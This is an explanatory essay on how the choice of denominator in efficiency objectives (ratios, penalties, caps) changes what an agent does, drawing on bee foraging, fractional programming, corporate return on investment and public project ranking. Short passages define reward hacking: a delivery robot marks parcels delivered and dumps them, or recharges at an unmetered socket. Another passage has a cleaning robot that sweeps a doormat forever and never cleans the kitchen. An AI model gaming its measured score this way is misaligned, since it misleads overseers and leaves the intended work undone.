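# How the choice of denominator in an efficiency objective shapes what an agent does

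## What an efficiency objective is and what its denominator does

An efficiency objective is a goal that rewards output relative to the resources used to produce it. Examples are parcels delivered per hour and grain grown per litre of irrigation water. Engineers write such goals for robots and software, and biologists use them to predict how animals gather food. The denominator is the resource below the fraction line, and changing it can reverse what the same agent does in the same surroundings.

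An *agent* is anything that chooses actions by their results, such as a delivery robot choosing a street. Its *objective* is the quantity its choices should increase, such as parcels delivered per hour. *Output* is the part of that quantity the designer wants more of (here, parcels), and a *resource* is anything the agent uses up or occupies, such as time or battery charge. The *denominator* is the resource, or bundle of resources, by which the objective divides output (here, hours). The word also applies loosely to anything the objective subtracts from output or caps instead of dividing by it.

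Resources matter because they have other uses. The *opportunity cost* of spending a resource is the value of the best alternative use the agent gives up. If a van could have earned $40 in an hour of moving furniture, spending that hour on parcel delivery has an opportunity cost of $40. Opportunity cost is one common reason for putting time in the denominator. Classical models of animal feeding assume that animals maximize food per unit of time. Bateson and Kacelnik (1996) explain in *Rate currencies and the foraging starling* that the models assume this because maximizing that rate is consistent with losing as few alternative opportunities as possible.

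An objective can contain only what someone can measure, so most objectives rely on a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what the designer wants, such as a "delivered" scan for a parcel in the customer's hands. *Reward hacking* means raising the measured score without doing what the designer meant it to measure. A delivery robot could do this by scanning parcels as delivered and then dumping them, which inflates the measured output, or by recharging at an unmetered socket, which lowers the measured energy use in the denominator.

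### A delivery robot with two routes

Suppose a robot has ten parcels to deliver and can take either of two routes.

| Route | Time | Energy | Parcels per hour | Parcels per kWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1 hour | 4 kWh | 10 | 2.5 |
| Slow | 2 hours | 1 kWh | 5 | 10 |

Both routes deliver all ten parcels, so an objective that counts only parcels gives the robot no reason to prefer either. Putting hours in the denominator favors the fast route, which delivers 10 parcels per hour against the slow route's 5. Using kilowatt-hours instead, with nothing else changed, favors the slow route, which delivers 10 parcels per kilowatt-hour against the fast route's 2.5.

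The gap widens as the robot repeats its choice. Over an eight-hour shift, a robot maximizing parcels per hour delivers 80 parcels on 32 kWh, and one maximizing parcels per kWh delivers 40 parcels on 4 kWh. Neither robot is malfunctioning, and neither balances speed against electricity use. Parcels per hour doesn't count electricity, so the first robot would still take the fast route if it used 40 kWh.

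Robotics researchers face a version of this choice with swarms of foraging robots, which search an area and carry what they find back to a base. *Maximizing Energy Battery Efficiency in Swarm Robotics* (2019) reports that most earlier work measured the swarm's efficiency by time spent foraging. It criticizes the earlier studies that did measure energy for counting only what the robots used while foraging and ignoring the charge left idle in each battery. A designer who chooses energy as the denominator therefore still has to decide whether to include unused charge.

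### The honeybee experiment

Biologists can calculate what an animal would do under each denominator and compare that with what it actually does. A honeybee worker, for example, collects nectar in her crop, an internal pouch, and flies home to unload it. Workers often leave with their crops only partly full, even when the flowers are not running out of nectar. A forager maximizing energy per unit of time would be expected to fill up before flying home, because the next flower is worth nearly as much as the last.

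Schmid-Hempel, Kacelnik and Houston (1985), in *Honeybees maximize efficiency by not filling their crop*, tried a different denominator. Let *G* be the energy in the nectar from one trip, *C* the energy the bee burns on that trip, and *T* the length of the trip, including the time she spends unloading in the hive. They compared two quantities:

- net rate, (*G* − *C*)/*T*, the net energy gained per unit of time;
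- efficiency, (*G* − *C*)/*C*, the net energy gained per unit of energy spent.

Both are efficiency objectives in the wider sense and differ only in their denominators, but biologists use the word "efficiency" only for the second.

They predict different loads because nectar is heavy. In the model, each milligram of nectar raises a bee's metabolic rate in flight by about 1 percent of the unloaded rate. In the paper's example, a bee flies for 20 seconds between flowers, spends 12 seconds on each flower and collects about 10 joules of sugar per visit. By the paper's equations, the bee uses about 0.7 joules to fly to one more flower and feed there when its crop is empty, and about 1.3 joules when its crop is nearly full.

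That increase in energy use per visit has little effect on net rate, which divides the net gain by time. Every visit still takes 32 seconds, and its net gain falls only from about 9.3 joules to 8.8. The trip also includes about 280 seconds of travel and unloading however much the bee collects, and making more visits spreads that time over a larger gain. Net rate therefore keeps rising until the crop is full, at about 55 visits. The increase matters much more for efficiency, which divides by energy, because each visit comes to use about three-quarters more of it. Travel and unloading, which favoured a long stay when the denominator was time, use very little energy, so efficiency peaks at 19 visits.

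The difference in load is much larger than the difference in score. A bee that leaves after 19 visits gains energy at about 200 milliwatts and nets about 9.9 joules for each joule she spends. One that fills up gains energy faster, at 245.5 milliwatts, but nets about 8.7 joules for each joule she spends.

To separate the two predictions, Schmid-Hempel and his co-authors trained twelve marked bees to feed at a patch of three artificial flowers 30 metres from the hive. Each flower held one microlitre of sugar solution, and the experimenters refilled it after every visit so that the patch never ran out. They used a sliding cover to control how long each bee had to fly before landing on the next flower, from an average of about 4 seconds for one bee to about 50 for another. Carrying a heavy load takes more energy when flights are longer. Bees that maximize efficiency should therefore collect much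 smaller loads as the flights lengthen, whereas bees that maximize net rate should fill up in nearly all conditions.

The loads shrank. The experimenters used each bee's own travel, handling and hive times to calculate how many flowers she should visit under each currency, the biologists' word for the quantity a forager maximizes. The observed numbers did not differ significantly from the efficiency predictions but differed sharply from the net-rate predictions. The match was looser when the flights between flowers were long. The metabolic rates came from earlier literature rather than from these twelve bees, so the experimenters tried doubling and halving them, and efficiency still fitted better than net rate.

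Neukirch's (1982) *Dependence of the Life Span of the Honeybee* found that the total amount of flying a worker can do in her life seems to be fixed. Schmid-Hempel and colleagues used this finding to explain why a bee would economize on energy even when sugar is plentiful. If flight wears a worker out, each joule she burns permanently reduces her capacity to forage, so she delivers the most over her life by getting the most from each joule. On the figures above, a worker with a fixed number of joules to use would bring home about 14 percent more by leaving after 19 visits than by filling up, though she would take longer to do it.

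This answered an old objection to efficiency as a currency. *Time and energy constraints and the relationships between currencies in foraging theory* (Ydenberg, Welham and colleagues, 1994) illustrates the objection with two options. One returns 2 joules for 1 joule spent, and the other returns 5 for 3. The first is more efficient, but the second leaves the animal with more energy, so early theorists discarded efficiency. However, an animal with only 3 joules to spend can take the first option three times and collect 6 joules, rather than 5 from the second. Ydenberg and colleagues argue that the better currency depends on whether time or energy runs out first.

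### What later studies found

*Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, a recent study of how neighbouring colonies divide up a landscape, still follows the 1985 reading, citing honeybees as the example of efficiency and starlings as the example of net rate. A different behaviour, the waggle dance by which a returning bee advertises a food source, provides some support. In experiments by Seeley (1994) that Collison summarizes, the dancers seemed to register a source's profitability by the energetic efficiency of their foraging, not by the gain per trip or the rate of gain.

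The evidence for the mechanism is weaker. Moffatt (2000), in *Changes in the metabolic rate of the foraging honeybee*, measured the metabolism of free-flying bees at automatic feeders and found that it rose with the sugar flow rate, even when the crop held the same weight. Moffatt concluded that the carried weight does not determine how much energy foraging uses, and that the efficiency explanation therefore "loses support". This matters because, if carrying a load used no extra energy, the 1985 equations would predict a full crop under either denominator.

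Stabentheiner and Kovac (2016), in *Honeybee economics*, also failed to confirm that bees raise their efficiency at a food source by leaving early. In the 22 bees they measured, efficiency during the stay either rose with the volume a bee drank or did not change. Their bees drank from a single feeder in a small chamber, without the flights between flowers that account for most of the energy spent carrying a load in the 1985 model, so the test is not a direct repeat. They do point to a similar result from an experiment in which bees flew between flowers. Their bees changed strategy with the flow of sugar, which a single fixed denominator does not describe well. When sugar flowed freely, the bees burned extra energy to warm their bodies, which let them drink faster. When the experimenters restricted the flow, extra warmth no longer guaranteed faster drinking, and the bees saved energy by heating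 themselves less as the air grew warmer.

Other researchers explain partial loads without energetic efficiency. In *Paying for information*, Dornhaus, Collins and colleagues modelled a forager that can learn about better food sources at home and so benefits from returning early. Higginson and Houston (2015), in *The influence of the food–predation trade-off on the foraging behaviour*, put the risk of death in the denominator. Their bee maximizes the energy she delivers before something kills her, which for small risks comes to energy per trip divided by the chance of dying on that trip. If visiting flowers is as dangerous as flying to them, risk is proportional to time, and the best load is the one that maximizes net rate. If visiting flowers is much more dangerous, the best load is close to the one that maximizes efficiency. A bee could therefore appear to be conserving energy when she is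 actually limiting her risk of death.

Bumblebees seem to use a different currency from honeybees, but it took an experiment designed to distinguish the two currencies to show this. *What Currency Do Bumble Bees Maximize?* (Charlton and Houston, 2010) re-examined four studies that had counted as evidence for net rate and found that efficiency explained the results equally well. A good fit to one denominator is weak evidence for it when another predicts nearly the same behaviour. In one of the studies, net rate predicted that a bee should leave a foxglove after the fourth flower and efficiency predicted the fifth; the bees left, on average, after 4.55.

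Pattrick, Symington and colleagues (2023), in *Bumblebees negotiate a trade-off between nectar quality and floral biomechanics*, gave bees a choice for which maximising efficiency and maximising net rate predicted different behaviour. Slippery vertical flowers held rich nectar but forced the bees to hover, while horizontal flowers held weaker nectar and let them land. Hovering raised the energy used per visit about elevenfold but the duration by only about a third. When the nectar differed greatly (50 percent sugar against 20), the bees chose the vertical flowers on about 99 percent of visits, although switching would have raised their efficiency. When the horizontal flowers held 35 percent sugar, switching improved both efficiency and net rate, and most of the bees switched. This is better evidence against efficiency than for net rate, because the two kinds of flower gave about the same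 net rate when the nectar differed greatly. Pattrick and colleagues suggest that bumblebees put the immediate flow of energy to the nest ahead of each worker's lifespan, and they note that a colony has limited time to grow and reproduce.

In the 1985 experiment, the twelve bees carried loads close to those that maximize energy gained per unit of energy used, and far from those that maximize energy gained per unit of time. Researchers still disagree about whether wear from flying, danger or information from the hive explains this.

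### Two questions for the designer

Unlike a biologist, who infers the denominator from observed behaviour, a designer chooses the denominator and gets the behaviour that results. The designer has to settle two questions before making that choice.

The first question is which resources to count. The delivery robot uses time and electricity, wears out its tyres, takes up space on the pavement and keeps customers waiting, and any combination of these could go in the denominator. The second question is what could settle that choice. Perhaps the facts are enough, such as how much charge the depot can supply before morning. Or perhaps two people could agree on all such facts and still want different denominators, because one pays for the electricity and the other is waiting for a parcel.

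## Choosing between a ratio, a penalty and a cap

Picking the denominator still leaves open how the resource enters the objective. Write *x* for the agent's action, *N* for the output it produces and *D* for the amount of the resource it uses. The designer can tell the agent to do one of three things:

- maximize *N*/*D* (a ratio);
- maximize *N* − *λD* (a penalty), where the *penalty coefficient* *λ* is the amount of output that one unit of the resource is worth;
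- maximize *N* while keeping *D* at or below a limit *B* (a cap).

Suppose a machine that runs for *x* hours produces 10√*x* units of output, so each extra hour adds less than the one before. It uses 4 units of electricity to start up and 1 unit for each hour it runs, for a total of *x* + 4.

An agent maximizing output per unit of electricity runs the machine for 4 hours. The ratio rises as long as the next unit of electricity adds more output than the average unit so far. The next unit adds 5/√*x* (the derivative of 10√*x*) and the average is 10√*x*/(*x* + 4). Both equal 2.5 at *x* = 4. Under a penalty with *λ* = 1, the agent runs the machine until the next unit of electricity adds only 1 unit of output, at 25 hours. Under a cap of 100 units, it runs the machine until the electricity is gone, at 96 hours.

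| Objective | Hours | Output | Electricity | Output per unit | Output from one more unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio | 4 | 20 | 8 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Penalty, *λ* = 1 | 25 | 50 | 29 | 1.72 | 1 |
| Cap, *B* = 100 | 96 | 98 | 100 | 0.98 | 0.51 |

The machine and the denominator are the same in every row, yet the longest run is 24 times the shortest.

### The price inside a ratio

A ratio seems to spare the designer from putting a price on the resource, since no *λ* appears in it. In fact it contains one. Let *q* be the best ratio any action can achieve, which is 2.5 for the machine. Then *N*/*D* ≤ *q* for every action. If *D* is positive, multiplying both sides by it gives

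*N* − *qD* ≤ 0 for every action.

The action with the best ratio makes *N* − *qD* equal zero, which is its maximum. Conversely, any action that makes *N* − *qD* zero has the ratio *q*. Maximizing the ratio therefore picks the same action as a penalty with coefficient *q*. For the machine, 10√*x* − 2.5(*x* + 4) peaks at *x* = 4, where it equals 20 − 20 = 0.

The delivery robot from the previous section fits the same pattern. Its best rate is 10 parcels per hour, so it behaves as though an hour were worth 10 parcels. The fast route then scores 10 − 10 = 0, and the slow route scores 10 − 20 = −10.

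Dinkelbach (1967), in *On Nonlinear Fractional Programming*, built an algorithm on this equivalence and credited the theorem to Jagannathan (1966). Chen, Zheng and Xia (2025), in *Accelerated Dinkelbach Method*, require *N* and *D* to be continuous, *D* to be positive for every available action, and the set of actions to be compact, which for ordinary numerical choices means that it is bounded and includes its edges. Continuity and compactness guarantee that a best action exists, and positivity permits the multiplication. *Balancing Timeliness and Privacy in Discrete-Time Updating Systems* (2025) also requires the set to be connected, but the argument above does not depend on this. *QUBO-Based Calibration for Regression Trees* (2026) cites an extension to problems where some choices are whole numbers, so the result also covers choices between separate options, such as two routes.

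A designer rarely knows *q* in advance. Dinkelbach's algorithm finds it by guessing a penalty per unit of electricity, letting the agent choose its best action under that penalty, and using the resulting ratio as the next penalty. Suppose the machine can run for at most 96 hours and the first penalty is zero. The agent runs it for all 96 hours and achieves a ratio of 0.98. With a penalty of 0.98, it cuts the run to 26 hours and achieves 1.70. The next rounds give 8.7 hours and 2.32, then 4.6 hours and 2.49, then 4.02 hours and 2.50. *Energy Efficiency in Secure Multi-Antenna Systems* (2015) notes that the method still converges when the output and electricity-use curves create local peaks, provided that each round finds the best action overall. Finding that action can be computationally very hard.

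The rate *q* depends on the activity itself, not on how else the resource could be used. If a better machine doubles output at every running time, *q* doubles to 5 and the ratio agent still stops at 4 hours. The penalty agent, whose penalty is still 1 per unit, now runs for 100 hours.

The ratio agent's run length also depends on how much of the fixed cost the designer counts. With a start-up cost of *F* units, it runs for exactly *F* hours, so if the designer counts only 1 of the 4 start-up units, the run shrinks from 4 hours to 1. The penalty agent's run stays at 25 hours, because a cost that doesn't vary with *x* can only affect whether the agent starts the machine. In the honeybee model, the fixed cost was travel and unloading.

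### Shadow prices and caps

With a cap, the designer limits how much electricity the machine can use, and that limit determines the *shadow price* of electricity, which is the extra output that one more unit of a limited resource would allow. Raising the cap from 100 units to 101 allows a 97th hour and lifts output from 97.98 to 98.49, so the shadow price is about 0.51. A cap has a positive shadow price only if it is a *binding constraint*, one that stops the agent from producing more. If the machine overheated after 50 hours, the cap of 100 would not bind, and extra electricity would not increase output.

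Every penalty corresponds to some cap. Suppose an action maximizes *N* − *λD* for a positive *λ*, and set a cap at the amount of resource that action uses. Any action that produced more within the cap would also score higher under the penalty, so no such action exists. Everett (1963) proved this in *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources* and called the method "fail-safe", meaning that it may not find a solution, but any solution it finds is a true one. By this theorem, the penalty agent's 25 hours are also the best choice under a cap of 29 units, and the ratio agent's 4 hours are the best choice under a cap of 8.

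Going from a cap to a penalty is less reliable. It works for the machine, where *λ* = 0.51 reproduces the cap of 100, because each extra hour adds less than the last. It can fail when returns are increasing. *Theory of Lagrange Multipliers for Constrained Optimization Problems* (Falk, 1967) gives an example that amounts to an agent with output *x*² and resource use *x*, where *x* lies between 0 and 1. With a cap of ½, the best choice is *x* = ½, but no penalty produces that choice. When *λ* is below 1, the agent chooses *x* = 1 and breaks the cap, and when *λ* is above 1, it chooses *x* = 0.

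Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning*, argue that this failure is a practical danger in training neural networks, where the convexity that would rule it out is rare. In one of their examples, the goal was to set at least half of a network's parameters to zero, and it took seven full training runs to find, by trial and error, a penalty coefficient that came close enough. A method that treats the requirement as a constraint can do it in one run, by raising the coefficient while the network violates the requirement and lowering it when the network more than meets it.

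Ramirez and colleagues also argue that a cap improves accountability, because anyone can check whether the machine used more than 100 units. Raising the cap to 120 is a visible concession, whereas lowering *λ* from 0.51 to 0.46 has the same effect on the machine but looks like routine tuning. This is a good reason to use a cap for a limit that the agent must not break. They accept that a penalty may suit a softer preference, where using more of the resource is worse but no particular amount is forbidden.

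### When a ratio is the right form

The ratio agent has a best run length only because of the 4 start-up units. Without them the ratio is 10√*x*/*x* = 10/√*x*, which grows without limit as the run gets shorter, so no run length is best. An hour's run scores 10, while a run of a hundredth of an hour scores 100 and produces a single unit of output. Dinkelbach's conditions exclude this case because the denominator is zero at *x* = 0, and removing that point leaves the set of run lengths without its lower endpoint.

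The usual fix is an *output floor*, a minimum amount the agent has to produce. With a floor of 50, the agent without start-up costs runs for 25 hours and stops. The floor then determines how much the agent makes, and the ratio only keeps it from using more electricity than it needs to make that amount. A designer who adds a floor to a ratio should therefore set the floor as carefully as they would set a cap.

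A small scale can still be the right choice if the agent can start a fresh run whenever it likes or has many identical machines. Twelve runs of 4 hours use 96 units of electricity and produce 240 units of output, while one long run on 100 units produces 98. No run yields more than 2.5 units of output per unit of electricity, so 100 units can never produce more than 250, and the short runs come close to that limit. When runs can be repeated, an extra unit of electricity yields about 2.5 more units of output, which is the rate at which the ratio trades output against electricity.

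The right form therefore depends on the opportunity cost of the resource. Suppose the designer has 100 units of electricity. We can compare what the three agents achieve under different assumptions about the units left over from the first run.

| Use of the remaining electricity | Ratio (4 hours) | Penalty (25 hours) | Cap (96 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 50 | 98 |
| Sell each unit for the value of one unit of output | 112 | 121 | 98 |
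| More runs of the same length | 240 | 150 | 98 |

A cap works best if the electricity has no other use. If someone will buy it at a known price, a penalty with *λ* set to that price works best. A ratio works best when the best alternative use of a unit is another round of the same activity.

Many of the practical cases in *Fractional Programming* (Frenk and Schaible, 2004) repeat in this way. In a maintenance schedule, for instance, a firm inspects and repairs a machine, waits, and inspects it again. The firm minimizes the expected cost of a cycle divided by the expected time between inspections, so it gains nothing from a cheap cycle that recurs too often.

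In some models of return per unit of cost, "cost" stands for pollution, or for the probability of a disaster in nuclear power generation. A ratio puts no limit on the total pollution or risk. A thousand identical plants have the same output per unit of disaster risk as one plant, but roughly a thousand times the risk if each plant's risk is small. Where the total matters, the objective also needs a cap or a penalty on it.

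### Return on investment in firms

Companies have long seen managers keep their divisions small to improve a ratio. Suppose a division earns 30 a year on 100 of capital, a return on investment of 30 percent, and its manager's bonus depends on that return. The manager could add a project that earns 4 a year on another 20 of capital. The firm pays 10 percent a year for capital, so the project would cost 2 a year and leave the owners 2 better off. But it would lower the division's return to 34/120, or 28.3 percent, so the manager turns it down.

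The same incentive applies to what the division already owns. Suppose 60 of its capital is in a plant that earns 12, a return of 20 percent. Selling the plant leaves 18 earned on 40, so return on investment rises to 45 percent, although the firm has lost a business earning twice its cost of capital. Accounting courses cover both errors. LibreTexts' *Using Residual Income (RI) to Evaluate Performance* describes a manager with a 20 percent return who has a reason to shed every investment yielding less, even when the company requires only 10 percent. The accountants' body ACCA gives an example in which disposing of assets that earn 13 percent, more than the cost of capital, would raise the division's return on investment.

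The standard remedy is *residual income*, which is profit minus a charge for the capital used. With a 10 percent charge, the division's residual income is 30 − 10 = 20. The new project raises it to 34 − 12 = 22, and selling the plant lowers it to 18 − 4 = 14, so the manager accepts the project and keeps the plant. Residual income is a penalty objective with *λ* set to the cost of capital. Judging the manager by return on investment amounts to charging 30 percent, the division's own average, for capital that costs the firm 10 percent. Ranking projects by return on capital is better justified when capital is rationed, so that accepting one project means giving up another.

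Balachandran (2006), in *How Does Residual Income Affect Investment?*, tested whether managers respond this way. The test uses a textbook argument, in print since 1965, about a manager with three possible projects. The first has the highest return. The second returns less, but more than the firm's cost of capital. The third returns less than the cost of capital, but more than the interest rate on debt. A manager paid on return on investment may take only the first, and one paid on residual income takes the first two. One paid on earnings takes all three, because earnings include a charge for interest but none for shareholders' money. Firms that adopt residual income should therefore invest more if they previously paid managers on return on investment, and less if they previously paid them on earnings.

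Balachandran found 181 firms that had adopted residual income in executive pay between 1986 and 1998, and could identify the performance measure used before and obtain accounts for 123 of them. Investment showed no sign of changing in the pooled sample. When Balachandran split the sample by the earlier measure, investment moved in opposite directions in the two groups, as predicted, with a gap of roughly 5 to 6 percent of total assets in most versions of the test. The evidence within each group was weaker, and its statistical significance depended on the control variables. The firms also chose when to switch, so something else about them could account for part of the gap. Still, the split explains why earlier studies that pooled all adopters had disagreed.

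In the *Harvard Business Review*, Prahalad and Hamel call the broader habit "denominator management". Executives learn that cutting investment and staff improves the ratio more easily than raising revenue does. When the industry later recovers, the firm has to rebuild the skills it let go.

### Agents that act over many steps

The machine's agent made a single choice, but most agents make a series of choices, each affecting what they can do next. The standard model for this is a *Markov decision process* (MDP). It consists of the states the agent can be in, the actions available in each state, and the probability of each next state, which depends only on the current state and action. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state.

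Chen, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes for Efficiency with Surveillance Tasks*, attach a reward *R*, zero or more, and a positive cost *C* to every action in every state. They define a policy's efficiency as the expected value of

(*R*₀ + *R*₁ + … + *R*ₙ) / (*C*₀ + *C*₁ + … + *C*ₙ)

as the number of steps *n* grows without limit. If every action costs 1, this is the average reward per step, a more familiar objective.

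There are usually far too many policies to compare one by one. In an MDP where the agent can get from any state to any other, the search becomes manageable if the unknowns are frequencies instead of policies. Let *γ*(*s*, *a*) be the long-run fraction of steps on which the agent is in state *s* and takes action *a*. Efficiency is then

Σ *γ*(*s*, *a*) *R*(*s*, *a*) / Σ *γ*(*s*, *a*) *C*(*s*, *a*).

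The fractions cannot be negative, they add up to 1, and the agent must enter each state as often as it leaves it. These conditions are all linear, but the objective is still a ratio.

A transformation that Charnes and Cooper published in 1962 removes the ratio. It divides every fraction by the average cost per step, which is the denominator. The new unknowns measure how often the agent takes each action per unit of cost. Total cost in these units is always 1, so the objective is just the numerator, which is linear. This makes the problem a linear program, meaning that its objective and constraints are all linear, and standard software solves it quickly. In each state, the resulting policy chooses actions in proportion to their frequencies in the solution.

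The transformation replaces the ratio with a cap, so the problem is now to collect as much reward as possible within a budget of one unit of cost. The ratio and the cap agree here, as they did for repeatable runs of the machine, because an agent that never stops can repeat its most efficient cycle indefinitely.

An agent that maximizes the ratio of reward to cost may neglect the work it is there to do, because another task is more efficient. Chen and colleagues warn that a system may maximize efficiency "by doing useless things". Suppose a cleaning robot gets a reward of 20 for cleaning the kitchen, at a cost of 8, and a reward of 1 for sweeping the doormat beside its charger, at a cost of 0.2. The kitchen returns 2.5 per unit of cost and the doormat returns 5. If the doormat keeps getting dusty, the most efficient policy is to keep sweeping it and never clean the kitchen.

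Their remedy is a required task. The designer names a set of target states, and the policy has to visit them infinitely often with probability one. The method first computes the most efficient policy. If that policy neglects the targets, the method mixes in a second policy that reaches every state, which the agent follows with a small probability *δ* at each step. Chen and colleagues derive how small *δ* must be to keep the loss of efficiency within any tolerance the designer sets.

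"Infinitely often" is a weak demand, however. A robot that cleans the kitchen once for every thousand sweeps of the doormat meets it, and scores 1,020/208, or about 4.90, against a maximum of 5. The less efficiency the designer is willing to lose, the less often this method may send the robot to the kitchen. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and leave open the problem of maximizing the frequency of visits. A designer who needs a clean kitchen can instead require a minimum frequency. This is an output floor, and it adds only one more linear constraint to the program.

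Their own case study does not test the remedy. A robot on a nine-by-nine grid looks for items and carries them to one of two destinations, and it receives a reward only when it reaches a destination. Because only the required task is rewarded, the most efficient policy, which settles into a loop of six squares, already includes deliveries and needs no correction.

### Averages of ratios and ratios of averages

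When an agent does many separate tasks, "output per unit of cost" can mean either the average of the tasks' individual ratios or total output divided by total cost, which equals average output divided by average cost. Suppose the agent completes two tasks with an output of 1 each, at costs of 1 and 9. The individual ratios are 1 and 0.11, and their average is 0.56. Total output divided by total cost is 2/10, or 0.2. If the agent keeps doing such pairs of tasks on a budget of 100, it completes 20 tasks, which matches the second figure, rather than the 56 implied by the first.

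The two measures also reward different improvements. Suppose the agent can cut either the cheap task's cost from 1 to 0.5 or the expensive task's cost from 9 to 1. The first change saves half a unit and raises the average of ratios to 1.06. The second saves eight units but raises that average only to 1, so an agent scored on it would choose the first. An agent scored on the ratio of averages would choose the second, which gives 1 rather than 0.21.

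The expected ratio and the ratio of expectations can be equal over a long enough run. *Synthesizing Systems with Optimal Average-Case Behavior for Ratio Objectives* (von Essen and Jobstmann, 2011) compares the expected ratio of a single endless run with the ratio of expected costs that Derman studied in 1962. If a policy always settles into the same recurring group of states, almost every run visits any given state with the same frequency. These runs therefore have the same ratio, which equals the ratio of the averages. This is why Chen and colleagues could start from an expected ratio and end up with one sum divided by another.

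No such guarantee holds when tasks are separate and each has its own score. If a designer scores each task as output divided by cost and trains the agent to raise its mean score, the designer has chosen the average of ratios, perhaps without meaning to.

Dinkelbach's result offers a solution because it also holds when *N* and *D* are averages. *Balancing Timeliness and Privacy in Discrete-Time Updating Systems* applies it to a ratio of two expected values. The designer scores each task as *N* − *qD*, where *q* is the current ratio of averages, and updates *q* as the agent improves. For the two tasks above, *q* is 0.2 and the scores are 0.8 and −0.8, which average zero. Reducing *D* by half a unit on the first task adds 0.05 to that average, and reducing it by eight units on the second adds 0.8.

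## When facts settle which costs belong in the denominator

Whether a cost enters as a divisor, a penalty or a cap, somebody has to decide which costs to count. Part of that decision is factual. Something is a resource for an agent only if using it has an opportunity cost, meaning that the agent could use it for more than one purpose and using it for one leaves less for the others.

Suppose a delivery robot runs off a solar panel and has no battery. Any electricity it doesn't use immediately is lost, so driving at full power takes nothing away from later deliveries. If its objective is parcels per kilowatt-hour, it will drive slowly to save electricity that nobody can use. With a battery, the same kilowatt-hour could power a delivery tonight, so there is a reason to count it in the denominator.

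The test also explains why analysts leave out sunk costs, meaning money already spent. The Australian Treasury's *Cost-Benefit Analysis (CBA)* (2025), a guide for officials comparing public projects, excludes them. A million dollars spent on last year's design work has no other use now, whichever project the officials choose.

What counts as a resource depends on the agent's final goal. If the robot's owner cares only about today's parcels, charge left at midnight is worthless, so the robot has no reason to save more than today's work requires. If the owner also wants parcels delivered tomorrow, the leftover charge has value.

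Dividing by resources therefore makes sense only for intermediate goals, which an agent pursues for the sake of something else. Parcels per hour is a sensible objective because the firm can put a saved hour to another use. A final goal already includes everything the agent wants, so a saved resource has no other use. Suppose a charity has $1 million and its only goal is to save lives. It can save one person for $2,000 and others for $5,000 each. If it maximizes lives per dollar, it saves one person and stops, although spending the whole sum would save about 200. Lives per dollar can still help the charity decide which program gets the next dollar, but not when to stop spending. If the charity should save money for some other purpose, that purpose belongs in the final goal.

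Some costs don't use up resources. Noise from a new road is bad for the neighbors, but the road agency couldn't have spent it on another road. Noise makes the output worse, so an analyst should subtract it from the numerator. The Australian Treasury's guide lists noise and air pollution beside construction and maintenance among the costs of a road, and defines the benefit-cost ratio as benefits divided by costs. An analyst who follows that formula literally will include noise in the denominator.

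### The limited-pool rule

Economists who rank public projects have argued for years about which costs belong in the denominator. They use two main scores, both calculated after converting future sums to their value today. *Net value* is benefits minus costs, and the *benefit-cost ratio* is benefits divided by costs. If money is unlimited, both scores lead to the same decisions, because a project with a positive net value also has a ratio above one, and the government should fund every such project.

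In *NPV versus BCR part 1*, the economist David Pannell gives a rule for an organization choosing among unrelated projects that compete for one limited budget. It should rank the projects by benefit-cost ratio and fund them from the top until the money runs out. The denominator should contain only the costs paid from that budget. The organization should subtract all other costs, such as what businesses spend to comply with a new regulation, from the benefits in the numerator.

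Suppose an agency has 10 to spend and three candidates.

| Project | Cost to the pool | Benefit | Net value | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20 | 10 | 2.0 |
| B | 5 | 14 | 9 | 2.8 |
| C | 5 | 12 | 7 | 2.4 |

An agency that ranks projects by net value funds A, which uses up the pool and yields a net value of 10, while one that ranks by ratio funds B and C, for a net value of 16. Both agencies want the largest total net value, but picking the project with the largest individual net value doesn't achieve it.

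Suppose B also costs local businesses 1. If the agency subtracts this cost from the numerator, B scores (14 − 1)/5 = 2.6 and still beats C's 2.4. If the agency adds it to the denominator, B scores 14/6 = 2.33 and loses to C. With a pool of 10, the agency funds both projects either way. With a pool of 5, it can fund only one, and its choice depends on where it counts the cost to businesses. Subtracting that cost from the numerator leads to the better choice, because funding B leaves the community better off by 14 − 1 − 5 = 8, while funding C leaves it better off by 12 − 5 = 7.

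The agency will spend the whole pool whichever projects it picks, so it should get the largest total of benefits minus outside costs it can from each unit. If B didn't get its 5 units, they would go to C and produce 2.4 of benefit each. Funding B therefore gives up 12 in benefits from C and adds the businesses' expense of 1, so B comes out ahead by 14 − 12 − 1 = 1. Putting the expense in the denominator counts it at 2.4 instead of 1, as though the businesses' money would otherwise have gone to C, and B then appears to fall short by 0.4.

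A single payment can also serve several outputs. In *Ranking environmental projects 16*, Pannell describes an organization that wanted to rank threatened species individually, even though protecting one would help others. He suggests assigning each species a share of the cost equal to its share of the benefits, but calls this a crude approximation. If an action costs 10 and brings benefits of 30 for a frog and 10 for a fern, the frog's share of the cost is 7.5 and the fern's is 2.5. Each species then has a benefit-to-cost ratio of 4, the same as the whole action. Pannell recommends ranking the actions instead, since those are what the organization pays for.

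### Critical ratios

The formal basis comes from an older paper, Weinstein and Zeckhauser's *Critical Ratios and Efficient Allocation* (1973), which considers an agency choosing among independent projects. Each project has a net benefit *v* and uses an amount *r* of a limited resource. The agency can fund any fraction *δ* of a project, from 0 to 1, and wants to maximize the sum of *δv* while keeping the sum of *δr* within the limit *R*. The best selection depends on a single number *λ*, the *critical ratio*. The agency funds every project whose *v*/*r* is above *λ*, rejects every project below it, and funds a project exactly at *λ* as far as the remaining resource allows.

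Suppose the agency funds part of a project with a ratio of 2 while rejecting part of one with a ratio of 4. Moving one unit of the resource from the first project to the second loses 2 units of benefit and gains 4, so a selection that allows this swap cannot be the best.

Their example has five projects and a limit of 70.

| Project | Net benefit | Resource used | Ratio | Fraction funded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
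| 4 | 40 | 10 | 4.0 | all |
| 3 | 100 | 40 | 2.5 | all |
| 2 | 60 | 30 | 2.0 | two-thirds |
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 1.0 | none |
| 5 | 30 | 40 | 0.75 | none |

The total is 180. Ranking by net benefit would have funded projects 3 and 2, for a total of 160.

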